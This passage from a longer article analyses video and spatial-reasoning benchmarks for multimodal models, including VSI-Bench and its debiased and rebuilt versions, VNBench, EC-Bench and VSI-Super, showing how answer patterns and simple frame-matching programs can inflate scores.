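2. Split the questions into five parts.
3. Fine-tune a language model on four of the parts. For VSI-Bench, that is about 4,100 questions with their answers.
4. Have the model answer the fifth part, which it has not seen, and mark the answers.
5. Start again from the original model with a different part held out, until every part has had its turn.

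Each question thus gets an answer from a model that did not train on it, so the model cannot score by memorizing individual answers. It has to rely on general knowledge and on patterns across the question set. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, and trained only a small number of added weights, which took about 20 minutes per benchmark on four GPUs. They ran the test on VSI-Bench, Video-MME and two still-image benchmarks, CV-Bench, which covers counts and positions, and MMMU, which contains exam questions from many subjects.

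| Benchmark | How the questions were written | Blind, before training | Blind, after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | From templates | 40.1 | 73.4 | 33.3 |
| VSI-Bench | From templates | 25.0 | 56.4 | 31.4 |
| MMMU | By people or language models | 34.9 | 43.5 | 8.6 |
| Video-MME | By people or language models | 35.3 | 41.7 | 6.4 |

The gains are largest on questions that a program generated from templates, because the same patterns recur across thousands of them. On VSI-Bench, the trained text-only model scores slightly above the 55.0% that Cai and colleagues measured for GPT-5 when it was given the videos, though the two averages may weight the tasks differently.

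The usual baselines do not reveal this. The frequency baseline, which scores 34.0%, ignores the objects named in the question. An untrained blind model uses those names, but it can draw only on general facts about rooms, not on patterns in this set of questions. Taken alone, Qwen's untrained score of 25.0% would suggest that the benchmark is hard to answer without seeing the video.

In VSI-Bench's appearance-order questions, the clock comes fourth in all 50 correct answers that include one, and a ceiling light comes first in more than 80% of those that include one. A model that learns these patterns in training can use the wording to rule out wrong options without seeing the video.

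Object size has the simplest pattern. Brown and colleagues gave a random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees, only the object's name and statistics on the sizes of such objects in the training parts. It scored 61.4%, about double the frequency baseline and roughly what people scored with the videos. The program relied almost entirely on the average size for each kind of object. Beds in VSI-Bench average 216 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 17, so guessing the average earns 90% of the credit for a bed that is 17 centimeters longer or shorter. Radiators vary far more, with an average of 146 centimeters and a standard deviation of 110. Guessing the average earns 20% for a radiator one standard deviation longer and nothing for one that much shorter.

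### What ordinary fine-tuning picks up

The 56.4% figure describes the benchmark, not any particular model. Developers who follow the rules do not train on VSI-Bench's answers, so their models can learn only patterns that also occur in separate training questions. To see how many of the benchmark's patterns do, Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's own procedure to generate 10,000 new questions from the training portions of the same scan collections. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on these questions and the accompanying videos, then tested it on VSI-Bench with and without the benchmark's videos.

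With the videos, the model's score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% after training, a gain of more than 20 points. Without them, it rose from 25.9% to 44.7%, a gain of almost 19 points. The videos added 10.8 points to the score before training and 12.4 points afterwards. The scores with video, taken alone, would therefore overstate how much the model improved at understanding rooms.

The blind result doesn't prove that the model ignores the video when it has one. The model might estimate the size of a bed from the frames when it can and answer 216 centimeters when it can't. When both methods give the right answer, we can't tell from the score which one the model used, which is the reason for removing such questions.

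### The debiased version

The random forest scores each question by how predictable its answer is from the text. In the general procedure that Brown and colleagues describe, a program removes a batch of the most predictable questions, retrains the forest on the rest, recomputes the scores and repeats. The scores must be recomputed because each removal changes the patterns in the remaining questions. For instance, if most of the counting questions with the answer "2" are removed, "3" may become the best guess.

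The published set, VSI-Bench-Debiased, came from a pilot version of this procedure that used hand-written filters for each type of question. The pilot removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, leaving 2,362. The table gives scores on the original and debiased sets, with and without the video. The Cambrian-S model in the table is a 7-billion-parameter version from shortly before the release, and InternVL3-9B is a general-purpose open-weight model.

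| Model | Original, with video | Original, blind | Gap | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 questions | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 | 32.5 | 11.1 | 41.5 | 28.2 | 13.2 |
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 | 46.9 | 19.2 | 58.3 | 32.3 | 26.0 |

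Blind scores fell most for the two fine-tuned models, by 13 and 15 points, as expected if those models had learned the patterns that the filters removed. The gap between their scores with and without video also widened. Removing the same number of questions at random did not change the gaps, so the widening came from which questions were removed.

The debiased set still contains shortcuts. Training on the 10,000 questions raised LLaVA-Video's score on this set by 17.4 points with the video and by 11.7 without it, so two-thirds of the gain does not require the video. There is also no single correct way to choose which questions to remove. When Brown and colleagues made one selection with the language model and another with the random forest, the two had only 68 questions in common out of 1,132.

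The filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 86% of the medium relative-direction questions and 69% of the hard ones, but only 2% of the easy ones. Easy questions now make up more than half of the relative-direction task, up from less than a quarter. Scores on the two versions therefore differ for reasons other than shortcuts, so a drop in a model's score from one to the other is hard to interpret by itself.

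### Ability or answer patterns

Papers on fine-tuned models nevertheless use that drop as evidence of what the models learned. Yang, Huang and colleagues report that Cambrian-S-7B falls from 67.5% to 59.9% on the debiased version and still beats Gemini 2.5 Pro. They take this as confirmation that the training taught more than language patterns. Gemini's score fell much less, from 51.5% to 49.1%, so Cambrian-S lost about a third of its 16-point lead. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion weights that score 62.7% and 63.3% on the original and 6.3 points less on the debiased version. It cites the small drop as evidence of "robust spatial cognition" and notes that the debiased scores exceed those of the best commercial models on the original.

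A drop of that size is weak evidence for either reading. LLaVA-Video's drop was 5.4 points before it was trained on 10,000 questions and 8.4 points after, even though nearly all of its gain on the original benchmark could be had without the video. The drops for Cambrian-S and the *Ouroboros-Spatial* models are between those two figures.

Separating better use of the video from learned answer patterns requires testing the same model with and without the video, both before and after fine-tuning. Only growth in the gap between the scores with and without the video counts as better use of the video. For LLaVA-Video, this gap grew by 1.6 points on the original VSI-Bench and by almost 6 points on the debiased version.

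The closest available "before" scores for Cambrian-S come from an earlier stage trained only on images, which got 25.8% with 32 frames and 17.4% blind. By the near-final version, the score had risen by about 40 points with the video and 30 without. This comparison is rough because the two stages also differ in general video training and number of frames. Part of both gains may also come from the model learning to answer in the right form, since it began below the guessing baseline. Still, the gap between the scores with and without video more than doubled, from 8 points to 19, and is well above that of any other model in the table. Cambrian-S seems to get more out of the video than the others, but it also owes much of its score to patterns that need no video.

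Another way to separate the two is to change the questions so that the old patterns no longer help a model answer them. *ReVSI*, the rebuilt version of VSI-Bench with corrected labels and more evenly spread answers, does this for seven of the eight tasks. On those seven, Cambrian-S-7B averages 65.7% on VSI-Bench and 49.1% on ReVSI, while Gemini 3 Pro rises from 57.2% to 60.9%. The breakdown for Cambrian-S shows where it still beats guessing.

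| Task | VSI-Bench score | Points above frequency baseline | *ReVSI* score | Points above frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 73.2 | 11.1 | 48.4 | −3.8 |
| Absolute distance | 50.5 | 18.5 | 60.5 | 20.4 |
| Object size | 74.9 | 45.0 | 65.5 | 48.1 |
| Room size | 72.2 | 39.1 | 46.7 | 25.8 |
| Relative distance | 71.1 | 46.0 | 37.1 | 11.3 |
| Relative direction | 76.2 | 28.3 | 48.5 | 16.6 |
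| Route plan | 41.8 | 13.4 | 37.0 | 6.8 |

The model beats the baseline by as much as before on absolute distance and object size, but no longer beats it on counting. *ReVSI* leaves out objects of nearly fixed size, such as beds, so common knowledge helps less on object size, though it can still help. The collapse on relative distance may have a narrower cause. The VSI-Bench questions are always about which object is nearest, while some in *ReVSI* are about which is farthest. A model that has learned to pick the nearest object regardless of the question would get those wrong even if it judged every distance correctly.

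Other fine-tuned models also gain less on *ReVSI* than on VSI-Bench. VST-7B, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 25 points higher than that model on the seven VSI-Bench tasks and 14 points higher on *ReVSI*. SpaceR-7B, trained by reinforcement learning from a model of the same type, scores 5.5 points higher than its starting model on VSI-Bench but 3.4 points lower on *ReVSI*.

The effect that fine-tuning can have on a model is clearest in counting. *ReVSI* tested models on videos with the counted object cut out, so the correct answer was "0". Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave that answer 55.8% of the time, while the fine-tuned VST-7B did so 1.1% of the time. With an entirely black video, the figures were 99.8% and 0.4%. Cambrian-S-7B, also fine-tuned, scored 1.1% and 0.0% on the two tests. The fine-tuned models gave a number even when there was nothing to count, probably because training questions generated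 from lists of objects in the room never have zero as an answer. These models may still count objects that are in view, but they have learned to assume that the object is always present, as it is in VSI-Bench's questions but not always in real rooms.

By late 2026, specialized models had also moved ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's 60.9% on the rebuilt test. *SpatialSpeak*, whose model first learns to reconstruct scenes in 3D, reports 62.8%. That model scored 73.0% on VSI-Bench after training on a larger set that includes VSI-590K. *WoRld As a Program* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 66.1% on the rebuilt test for its system, WRAP, also trained partly on VSI-590K. In WRAP, separate software reconstructs the room as a cloud of 3D points and labels the objects in the frames. A model with 9 billion weights then writes a short program to compute the distance or direction.

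WRAP scores 86.6% on relative direction and 77.1% on absolute distance, far above what a model could score from answer patterns alone on *ReVSI*. Much of that ability comes from the measuring software, so the result does not show that the model itself perceives layouts better. On counting, WRAP scores 40.2%, below the 52.2% that always giving the most common answer would score. The newest commercial models in that comparison are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so it does not show how WRAP would rank against the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 generation.

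## VNBench and EC-Bench: finding and counting items in long videos

The objects to be counted in a room video stay in place, but in most other videos they come and go, sometimes many minutes apart. VNBench (June 2024) and EC-Bench (March 2026) both compare how well a model counts such items with how well it finds them. On VNBench, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 91% of the retrieval questions correctly but only 37% of the counting questions. On EC-Bench, whose videos are all over half an hour long, the best model gets 24% of the counts right, compared with 83% for people.

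### Items that do not belong in the video

VNBench adds unrelated items to ordinary videos. The method comes from needle-in-a-haystack tests for text, in which researchers hide one sentence in a long document and ask a model about it. A program adds a subtitle or picture to existing frames, or inserts a still picture as a separate short clip. Because the program chooses the items and times, nobody has to watch the video to determine the answers.

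Suppose the program adds an apple to a street scene at 0:20, a pear at 1:10 and another apple at 2:05. It can then generate questions about which fruit appeared, which came first, or how many times an apple appeared. The answers don't depend on the street scene, so one video can be used for all three tasks, and the designers can reuse it with new items if the old questions leak into training data.

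| Task | Question | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Which item appeared? | A subtitle; an inserted picture of a fruit; an inserted picture that is harder to recognize |
| Ordering | In what order did the items appear? | The same three kinds of item |
| Counting | How many times did the item appear? | Repeated subtitles; pictures pasted on parts of frames, sometimes several at once; repeated inserted pictures |

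Each of the nine variants has 150 four-option questions on videos of 10 seconds to 3 minutes. General knowledge helps little, because nothing about a street makes an apple more likely than a pear. The method's weakness is that the items stand out, so a model can notice a fruit in a street scene without understanding anything that happens in the street.

### Asking each question four times

A model sees each VNBench question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and gets credit only if it is right every time. Guessing independently each time would score about 0.4%, or (1/4)⁴, compared with 25% if each question were asked once. A model that always answers "A" also fails, because the correct answer moves to another letter.

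Some guessing strategies still work under this rule. A model that always picks "3", wherever it appears in the list, will be right all four times whenever the answer is 3. If 3 were the answer to a quarter of the counting questions, this model would score 25% on them, the same as under ordinary marking. The rule therefore lowers the random baseline to nearly zero but leaves the frequency baseline unchanged.

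The rule also lowers the scores of models that usually answer correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently at each attempt, gets all four attempts right only 66% of the time. VNBench scores are therefore not comparable with scores from four-option tests in which each question is asked once.

### From 2024 to 2026

In the designers' own tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 91% on retrieval, 73% on ordering and 37% on counting. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on retrieval and the same on ordering, but got only about a quarter of the counting questions right. The hardest variant was counting pasted pictures, which requires adding up items across the frame as well as over time. Gemini scored about 7% and GPT-4o scored zero on this variant.

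Open-weight models were far behind. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 44% on retrieval, less than 1% on ordering and 16% on counting. It may have scored higher on counting than on ordering because a model that tends to choose the same number can pass the four-order rule when that number is correct, and no equally simple habit would help with ordering.

Small open-weight models have since reached the level of the commercial models of 2024. Wizwand's *Needle In A Haystack (NIAH) on VNBench 4-try circular evaluation*, a leaderboard, lists these overall scores, along with scores on a set of longer videos:

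| Model | Overall | Longer videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| QViC-MF (7 billion weights) | 64.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 64.4 | 56.3 |
| LLaVA-Video (7 billion weights) | 62.5 | 40.4 |
| LLaMA-VID (7 billion weights) | 10.8 | 6.4 |

*Question-guided Visual Compression with Memory Feedback for Long-Term Video Understanding* (Yamao, 2026) presents QViC-MF, which uses the question to decide which visual details to keep as it works through the video. Its overall score is only 2 points above LLaVA-Video's, but it leads by 18 points on the longer videos. The two commercial models in the table are several generations old, so the results do not show that small models have caught up with current commercial ones.

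Keeping details matters more on VNBench than on most video tests. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and developers can compress this store to save memory. In *Task-Aware KV Compression For Cost-Effective Long Video Understanding* (2025), the Video-XL model scored 63.0% on VNBench with twofold compression and 52.9% with 32-fold compression. The same change lowered its score on Video-MME, a general test, by only 2 points.

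Similar tests cover newer commercial models. Hugging Face's *TimeScope*, from 2025, uses short video clips in place of still pictures, so some questions depend on movement, such as how many times a man swings his axe. The base videos last from one minute to eight hours. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes a chart of the results in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stays near 100% for videos of up to about 20 minutes and then drops. Hugging Face found that models were strong at retrieving static content and weak at analyzing motion. VSI-Super develops the insertion method further, testing recall and counting over hours of video.

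### Why finding is easier than counting

A model can answer a retrieval question after detecting the item once, but to count correctly, it has to detect every item and recognize when two frames show the same one. If it detects each item 95% of the time, it will detect all of ten items only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A model can also reach the correct total by missing one item and counting another twice.

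But missed items explain only part of the failure, because models also miscount when they don't have to search for the items. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,600 five-second animations of identical cubes or spheres that stay still while the camera turns. The videos show between 5 and 50 objects, with 100 videos for each of 26 different counts, so always giving the same answer scores at most 3.8%. Each model received ten frames and had to state the number of objects.

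Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27.6%, the small open-weight LLaVA-Video-7B 26.8% and GPT-5.4 25.7%. On a subset of 104 videos, twenty people who saw the same ten frames as the models averaged 90.8%, while the best models got 26.9%. The frames therefore contained most of the information needed for a correct count.

GPT-5.4 gave the right answer for 95% of the videos with 5 objects and 7% of the videos with 20. If it missed each object independently at a constant rate, it would have been right for about 81% of the videos with 20 objects. Yet its answers were within 10% of the true number in 70.5% of all videos. One would expect this pattern from a model that estimates the size of a group, less precisely as the group grows, instead of counting the objects one by one.

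LLaVA-Video-7B reached nearly the same score as GPT-5.4 in a different way. Five numbers (10, 12, 20, 30 and 50) made up 80% of its answers. It was right for 95% of the videos with 20 objects and 94% of those with 50, but for none of those with 40, a number it never gave. Chapus and colleagues found that when the true count was not one of these five numbers, the model tended to give the nearest of them. Its high scores at 20 and 50 are therefore not evidence that it can count that many objects.

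Most benchmarks would not reveal this habit, because most of their answers are small numbers. Chapus and colleagues examined nine other video benchmarks with counting questions. In each, the median answer was 5 or less, and the three most common answers covered at least 45% of the videos.

### EC-Bench: lists and counts from natural videos

EC-Bench requires models to search long videos for the items they count or list. *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark, which uses 152 videos with a median length of 47 minutes, including documentaries, sports broadcasts, cartoons and news programs. It has 841 counting questions, such as how many yellow cards the referee shows in a match, and 858 listing questions, such as which instruments the participants play. For both kinds,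 the model must also give the times at which the evidence appears. None of the questions is multiple-choice.

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions, answers and times. Fourteen professional annotators then checked the drafts against the videos and corrected 61% of them, and a second annotator checked each result. Drafting with Gemini could in principle favor Gemini models, though OpenAI's GPT-5 has the best listing score. The top three counting scores, two of them from OpenAI models, are within about a point of each other.

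The evidence is usually brief and scattered. A question has an average of 3.5 relevant stretches of video, with a median length of about 17 seconds. On average, almost 14 minutes separate the first stretch from the last. Annotators count an item that disappears and returns within 5 seconds as having appeared once.

For counting, the main metric is the share of exactly correct numbers. For listing it is F1, which combines precision P, the share of the model's items that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct items that the model lists:

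F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a video shows five instruments and a model lists four, three of them correct, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 67%. A language model decides which items match, since "fire truck" and "fire engine" should count as the same thing. On 100 listing questions, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with those of human markers.

Tsuchiya and colleagues tested 22 models, 16 of them open-weight. Most received 128 evenly spaced frames with timestamps, plus a transcript of the speech. The table shows a selection, and its last column measures how much the stretch of video containing the model's evidence overlaps with the correct stretch, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

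| | Listing (%) | Counting (%) | Overlap of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.6 | 83.0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 30.0 | 22.7 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9 | 20.5 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 25.9 | 20.0 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 23.7 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.8 | 23.1 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B (open-weight) | 25.5 | 14.0 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open-weight) | 16.0 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| InternVL3.5-38B (open-weight) | 12.6 | 15.0 | 0.03 |

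The best open-weight model is close to the commercial models on listing but not on counting. Scores are low in almost every genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro's counting score ranges from 16% on documentaries to 29% on sports. The exception is academic lectures, where it scores 50%, but these make up only 2% of the videos.

The paper describes its listing scores as averages of F1, but they probably are not. GPT-5's lists had an average precision of 0.60 and an average recall of 0.58, which would normally mean an F1 near 59%, about twice the reported score. For 15 of the 16 open-weight models, the listing score on questions about causes and sequences is an exact multiple of 1/139, as it would be if the team had marked each of 139 lists right or wrong. The human scores fit the same explanation. They match 55 correct lists out of 70 and 39 correct counts out of 47, and those 70 lists and 47 counts add up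 to the 117 questions that people answered. If the lists were marked this way, the comparison between models and people would still be fair, but a listing score of 30% would mean that 30% of the lists passed, and many of the others could be partly correct. The human counting score has a margin of error of about 11 points either way because it is based on only 47 questions.

Tsuchiya and colleagues report no guessing baseline. Most of the correct counts are between 1 and 8. If they are as unevenly distributed as the answers in the nine benchmarks that Chapus and colleagues examined, the most common count is correct for at least 15% of questions. Always giving that count would then match the best open-weight model's score. Against a baseline of 15%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's normalised score would be about 13%.

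Part of the gap between models and people comes from the input, because people watched the videos while the models received only selected frames. In a 47-minute video, 128 frames are 22 seconds apart, so a 17-second stretch has about a 77% chance of containing one. If a count depends on three such stretches, the frames capture all three less than half the time. The model also can't apply the 5-second rule properly, because when a logo appears in two neighboring frames, the frames don't show whether it stayed on screen in between.

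Gemini 2.5 Flash improved as it was given more frames, up to a moderate number, and then got worse. Qwen3-VL-8B followed a similar pattern. These tests are still a poor guide to what a model could do with its developer's own video processing, and they predate the newest models. *VideoNexus* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 85.0% on LVBench, which supplied some of EC-Bench's videos. LVBench's questions are different and multiple-choice, so the score is better evidence of progress in finding information in long videos than of progress in counting.

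### Whether a correct count came from the right items

A model can reach the correct count from the wrong items. If five instruments appear in a video and a model lists three of them plus two that never appear, its count of five is still correct. EC-Bench's listing questions can expose such mistakes, but most directly in the lists themselves. The counting questions are separate, so a model's list of instruments doesn't show how it counted yellow cards.

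Tsuchiya and colleagues report that models that list items better also tend to count better, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across the 22 models, although the correlation is about 0.60 when calculated from the average scores they print. Most of it comes from the difference between commercial and open-weight models, since the commercial ones are generally better at both tasks. The correlation is only about 0.1 within the 16 open-weight models and −0.4 within the six commercial ones. Six models are too few to establish a negative relation, but there is little reason here to expect that a model that lists better than others in its group will also count better.

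The times that models give as evidence are a more direct check on the counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best counter, has an average overlap of 0.16 with the correct stretch across both kinds of question. Such low averages show that a correct number on EC-Bench is weak evidence that the model found the items. The measure is crude, because it runs from the first piece of evidence to the last and ignores the gaps, so a model can raise its score by naming one very long stretch. It also gives zero to a model that fails to state a valid time. The published averages do not separate correct counts from wrong ones, so they cannot show how many correct counts were backed by the right evidence.

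Counting accuracy is also highest when a question has only a few relevant stretches of video and falls close to zero for several models when it has many, while the commercial models' listing scores stay fairly stable. Tsuchiya and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to combine evidence even when they find some of it. Guessing could also produce part of this pattern, because questions with more evidence tend to have larger answers, and a model that usually gives small numbers will get those wrong. For example, GPT-4o answered 3 when the maximum number of people trapped in capsules was 87, and 5 when AI-generated content appeared 26 times.

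Tsuchiya and colleagues tested the connection between listing and counting by changing the prompt on the same questions. They told four models to list and describe every instance, remove duplicates and only then give a number. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 21.2% for GPT-4o, from 20.5% to 22.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 8.9% to 11.9% for the open-weight LongVA. LongLLaVA gained only half a percentage point, but its average error fell from 190 to 52, so listing first mainly stopped it from giving numbers that were far too large.

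## VSI-Super: recall and counting over hours of video

Yang, Huang and colleagues released VSI-Super in November 2025 alongside Cambrian-S, their fine-tuned model for questions about rooms. The benchmark has a recall task on videos of up to four hours and a counting task on videos of up to two hours. They designed it to test "spatial supersensing", their term for building an internal model of the 3D world from continuous video and updating it as more video comes in.

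Later the same month, in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025) answered almost every recall question with a short program that compares single frames with words. They also found that Cambrian-S counts the same objects again each time a video repeats. A high score on either task is therefore weak evidence of the ability it was designed to test, though a low score on the recall task still indicates a real weakness.

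### Two tasks made from joined room tours

Both tasks reuse the room videos from VSI-Bench. For the recall task, a person takes one video and uses a Gemini image editor to add an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, to four frames, each time in a different spot. Unedited room tours then pad the video to 10, 30, 60, 120 or 240 minutes. The model must choose from four options the order in which the object appeared at, say, the toilet, the bathtub, the sink and the floor. Each length has 60 videos with one question each, so a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The random baseline is 25%, and an image model given no video scored 20%.

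Like VNBench, the recall task tests retrieval of inserted items, but it places them inside the scene. All four edits are in the same room tour, so a longer video gives the model more footage to search but no more edits to remember. The videos run at one frame per second, and each edit changes a single frame. A model that samples 128 of the 3,600 frames in an hour-long video has less than a 4% chance of seeing a given edit, so its score is a poor measure of its memory.

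For the counting task, Yang, Huang and colleagues join videos of room tours and ask how many objects of one kind, such as chairs, appear across all the rooms. The reference answer is the sum of the counts for each room, which is correct only if no room appears twice. They use 50 questions for each of four video lengths, from 10 to 120 minutes, and choose the questions so that small counts do not dominate. They score answers by mean relative accuracy, which gives no credit to an answer that is off by half or more.

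### Using surprise to manage a long video

Yang, Huang and colleagues found that Cambrian-S did badly on both tasks, so they built a separate method of feeding it video for each. Both methods depend on a small added network that learns to predict the visual encoder's representation of the next frame. The "surprise" of a frame is the cosine distance between the predicted and actual representations, which is small when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

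For recall, the system uses surprise to manage a fixed-size memory. It stores unsurprising frames at half the size and, when the memory is full, drops or merges the least surprising ones. When the question arrives after the video ends, the system retrieves the stored frames most similar to the question.

For counting, the system uses surprise to decide where to cut the video. It collects frames in a buffer until one is surprising enough to suggest a new room. The model then counts the objects in the buffered frames, and the system records the count, empties the buffer and starts again. The final answer is the sum of these counts.

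| Task | Input to Cambrian-S | 10 min | 30 min | 60 min | 120 min | 240 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 128 frames | 26.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Recall | One frame per second | 38.3 | 35.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recall | Surprise-based memory | 45.0 | 41.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Counting | 128 frames | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Counting | One frame per second | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
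| Counting | Surprise-based cuts | 40.6 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 34.0 | – |

On 10-minute recall videos, the memory helped Cambrian-S answer only four more questions correctly out of 60. It helped most on videos of an hour or more, where the ordinary version failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest commercial model in the comparison, scored 41.5% on hour-long recall videos, level with Cambrian-S, but could not fit two-hour videos into its context. It scored 10.9% on hour-long counting videos because its counts stayed low however many objects there were.

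Cambrian-S's totals rose with the true count, which Yang, Huang and colleagues take as a sign of better generalization. But a sum over segments would rise with the true count even if the model gave the same number for every room, since videos with more rooms usually contain more objects.

The method also suits the way the designers made the videos. They report spikes in surprise when an unusual object suddenly appears and when the scene changes abruptly. Editing a teddy bear into one frame produces the first kind of spike, and joining two room tours produces the second. In a continuous recording, objects rarely appear for only one frame, and people walk from room to room without a cut.

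### NoSense: matching frames to words

Udandarao and colleagues wrote a program for the recall task and called it NoSense, short for "no supersensing". It uses SigLIP 2, an encoder trained to represent an image and a matching text by similar lists of numbers, and has no language model. The program works as follows:

1. Encode one frame per second, each separately from the others.
2. Compare every frame with the name of the object, such as "teddy bear", and keep the four most similar frames.
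3. Put those four frames in order of time, and compare each one with a text that combines the object with each of the four places.
4. Score each answer option by how well its first place matches the first frame, its second place the second frame, and so on, and choose the option with the highest total.

NoSense uses time only to put four frames in order. It doesn't map the rooms or track anything from one frame to the next. The only benchmark-specific fact it uses is that the object always appears four times.

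| Program | 10 min | 30 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S with surprise-based memory | 45.0 | 41.7 | 40.0 |
| NoSense | 98.3 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| NoSense with one simple text template | 98.3 | 98.3 | 93.3 |
| NoSense with the raw question | 90.0 | 81.7 | 75.0 |

NoSense still scored about 95% on videos of two and four hours. The last row of the table shows a test in which the program compared frames with the whole question instead of just the object's name. This lowered accuracy, especially on longer videos, probably because they contain more unedited frames that resemble some other part of the question. Accuracy at 60 minutes was still 35 points above that of Cambrian-S.

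NoSense also stayed well ahead of Cambrian-S when it used weaker encoders, including a SigLIP 2 model with the same size and image resolution as the encoder inside Cambrian-S. That encoder's output evidently contains enough information to answer most of the questions, so Cambrian-S must lose or fail to use it at a later stage. This may happen when Cambrian-S shrinks each frame to 64 tokens before passing it to the language model.

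Before release, the designers checked for shortcuts by giving an image model no video, a single frame, 32 frames, or captions of 32 frames, and it never did better than chance. None of these tests could have exposed the shortcut, because 32 frames from a 10-minute video include any given edit only about 5% of the time. Udandarao and colleagues suggest that captions of every frame might have revealed it.

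### Playing the same video again

In the second test, on counting, Udandarao and colleagues joined each 10-minute video to itself up to five times. The correct answers stay the same, because a video of a room with four chairs still shows four different chairs when it plays twice.

Cambrian-S with surprise-based cuts had a measured score of 42.0% on the original videos, but only 3.6% with two repeats, which make a 30-minute video, and 0% with five. Length does not explain the drop, since the model scored 42.0% on ordinary 30-minute videos and 35.0% on ordinary hour-long ones. Its counts grew roughly in proportion to the number of times the video played.

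The metric makes a fall to zero almost unavoidable for a method that adds up counts from segments. If three showings triple the model's count, it can earn credit only where its original count was below half the true number, and a count that low would have scored zero on the original video. The fall to zero therefore shows that the method has no way of recognizing a room it has already counted, but it doesn't measure how badly the model counts within a room.

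Passing this test would not prove that a model can count, either, because a model that always answers "3" gives the same answer however often the video repeats. Udandarao and colleagues ran the test only on Cambrian-S, so their results don't show how other models handle repeated rooms.

### The designers' reply

Udandarao and colleagues sent their findings to the Cambrian-S team before publication and printed the reply, dated November 20, 2025, in an appendix. The team called the experiments sound and said some of the setups were "exactly what we had in mind", but disagreed about what the recall result means.

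They first argue that the meaning of a score depends on how people use a benchmark as well as on its design. They compare the recall task to needle-in-a-haystack tests for text. A search command finds the hidden text immediately, and a language model that can write code could run one. This would not show that the model understands long documents, but the test could still be useful for studying how models attend to long inputs. They say NoSense is likewise a tool for one kind of search, whereas their goal is a general multimodal model with a long memory.

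They also say they had thought of solutions like NoSense, so they assume the model does not know the question while it watches. People notice and remember things without knowing what they will be asked. The team admitted that their paper had not explained this clearly and promised to correct it.

The VSI-Super team conceded that counting by splitting a video at surprising moments fails when scenes repeat. They already knew this, and had left repeats out of the benchmark because including them would make a strong, general solution much harder to find. They said the next version should probably include repeats. They described the model and benchmark as a first step, and said they were collecting long real-world videos to replace the joined clips.

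The version of Yang, Huang and colleagues' paper published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has the same tasks and scores. They still calculate the counting answers by adding up the totals for each room, and they describe the benchmark as limited in "quality, scale, and generalizability". ICLR's website also lists the critique, *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, with an abstract that makes the same claims as before.

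### Whether an unknown question rescues the recall task

The comparison between NoSense and Cambrian-S is uneven, as the designers argue. Udandarao and colleagues say that NoSense works under the same constraints as Cambrian-S's recall method, but Cambrian-S selects which frames to keep before it receives the question. NoSense has the question from the start, so it can search every frame for the teddy bear. The test with the raw question doesn't remove this advantage, because NoSense still has the question while it processes the video.

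However, a small change would make NoSense comply with the rule. Instead of keeping four frames, it could store the encoder's output for every frame and search these outputs after the question arrives. It would then choose the same four frames and give the same answers. The encoder inside Cambrian-S represents a frame by 1,152 numbers, so at two bytes per number a four-hour video would take about 33 megabytes. Unlike Cambrian-S's memory, this memory grows with the video, but it is tiny for a system that runs a language model. To exclude frame matching, the designers would also need to limit memory very tightly.

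The designers' counting method does not follow the rule. It gets a count from the model at the end of each segment and then discards the frames, so the system has to know from the start which objects to count. In the reply, the rule covers only recall, but the reason for it, that people remember things without knowing what they will be asked, applies equally to counting.

The comparison with text search is a fair defense of the recall task as a memory test for language models. A multimodal model that gets 40% on questions that simple frame matching can answer has a real problem with long videos. But the original paper also claimed that the tasks expose "the need for true spatial reasoning", and a task that a search tool can solve does not do that. The critique also goes too far when it suggests that much of Cambrian-S's own recall score may come from matching frames. Udandarao and colleagues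 offer this only as plausible, and a model that misses more than half of the questions is at best using frame matching poorly.

### The simplest program that scores well

Udandarao and colleagues propose that benchmark designers routinely look for the simplest program that can exploit the regularities in a task. Unlike a blind baseline, such a program can use the video, but it lacks the ability the benchmark is meant to test. On the recall task, a blind baseline scored only 20%, while NoSense, a program of this kind, scored 98.3%.

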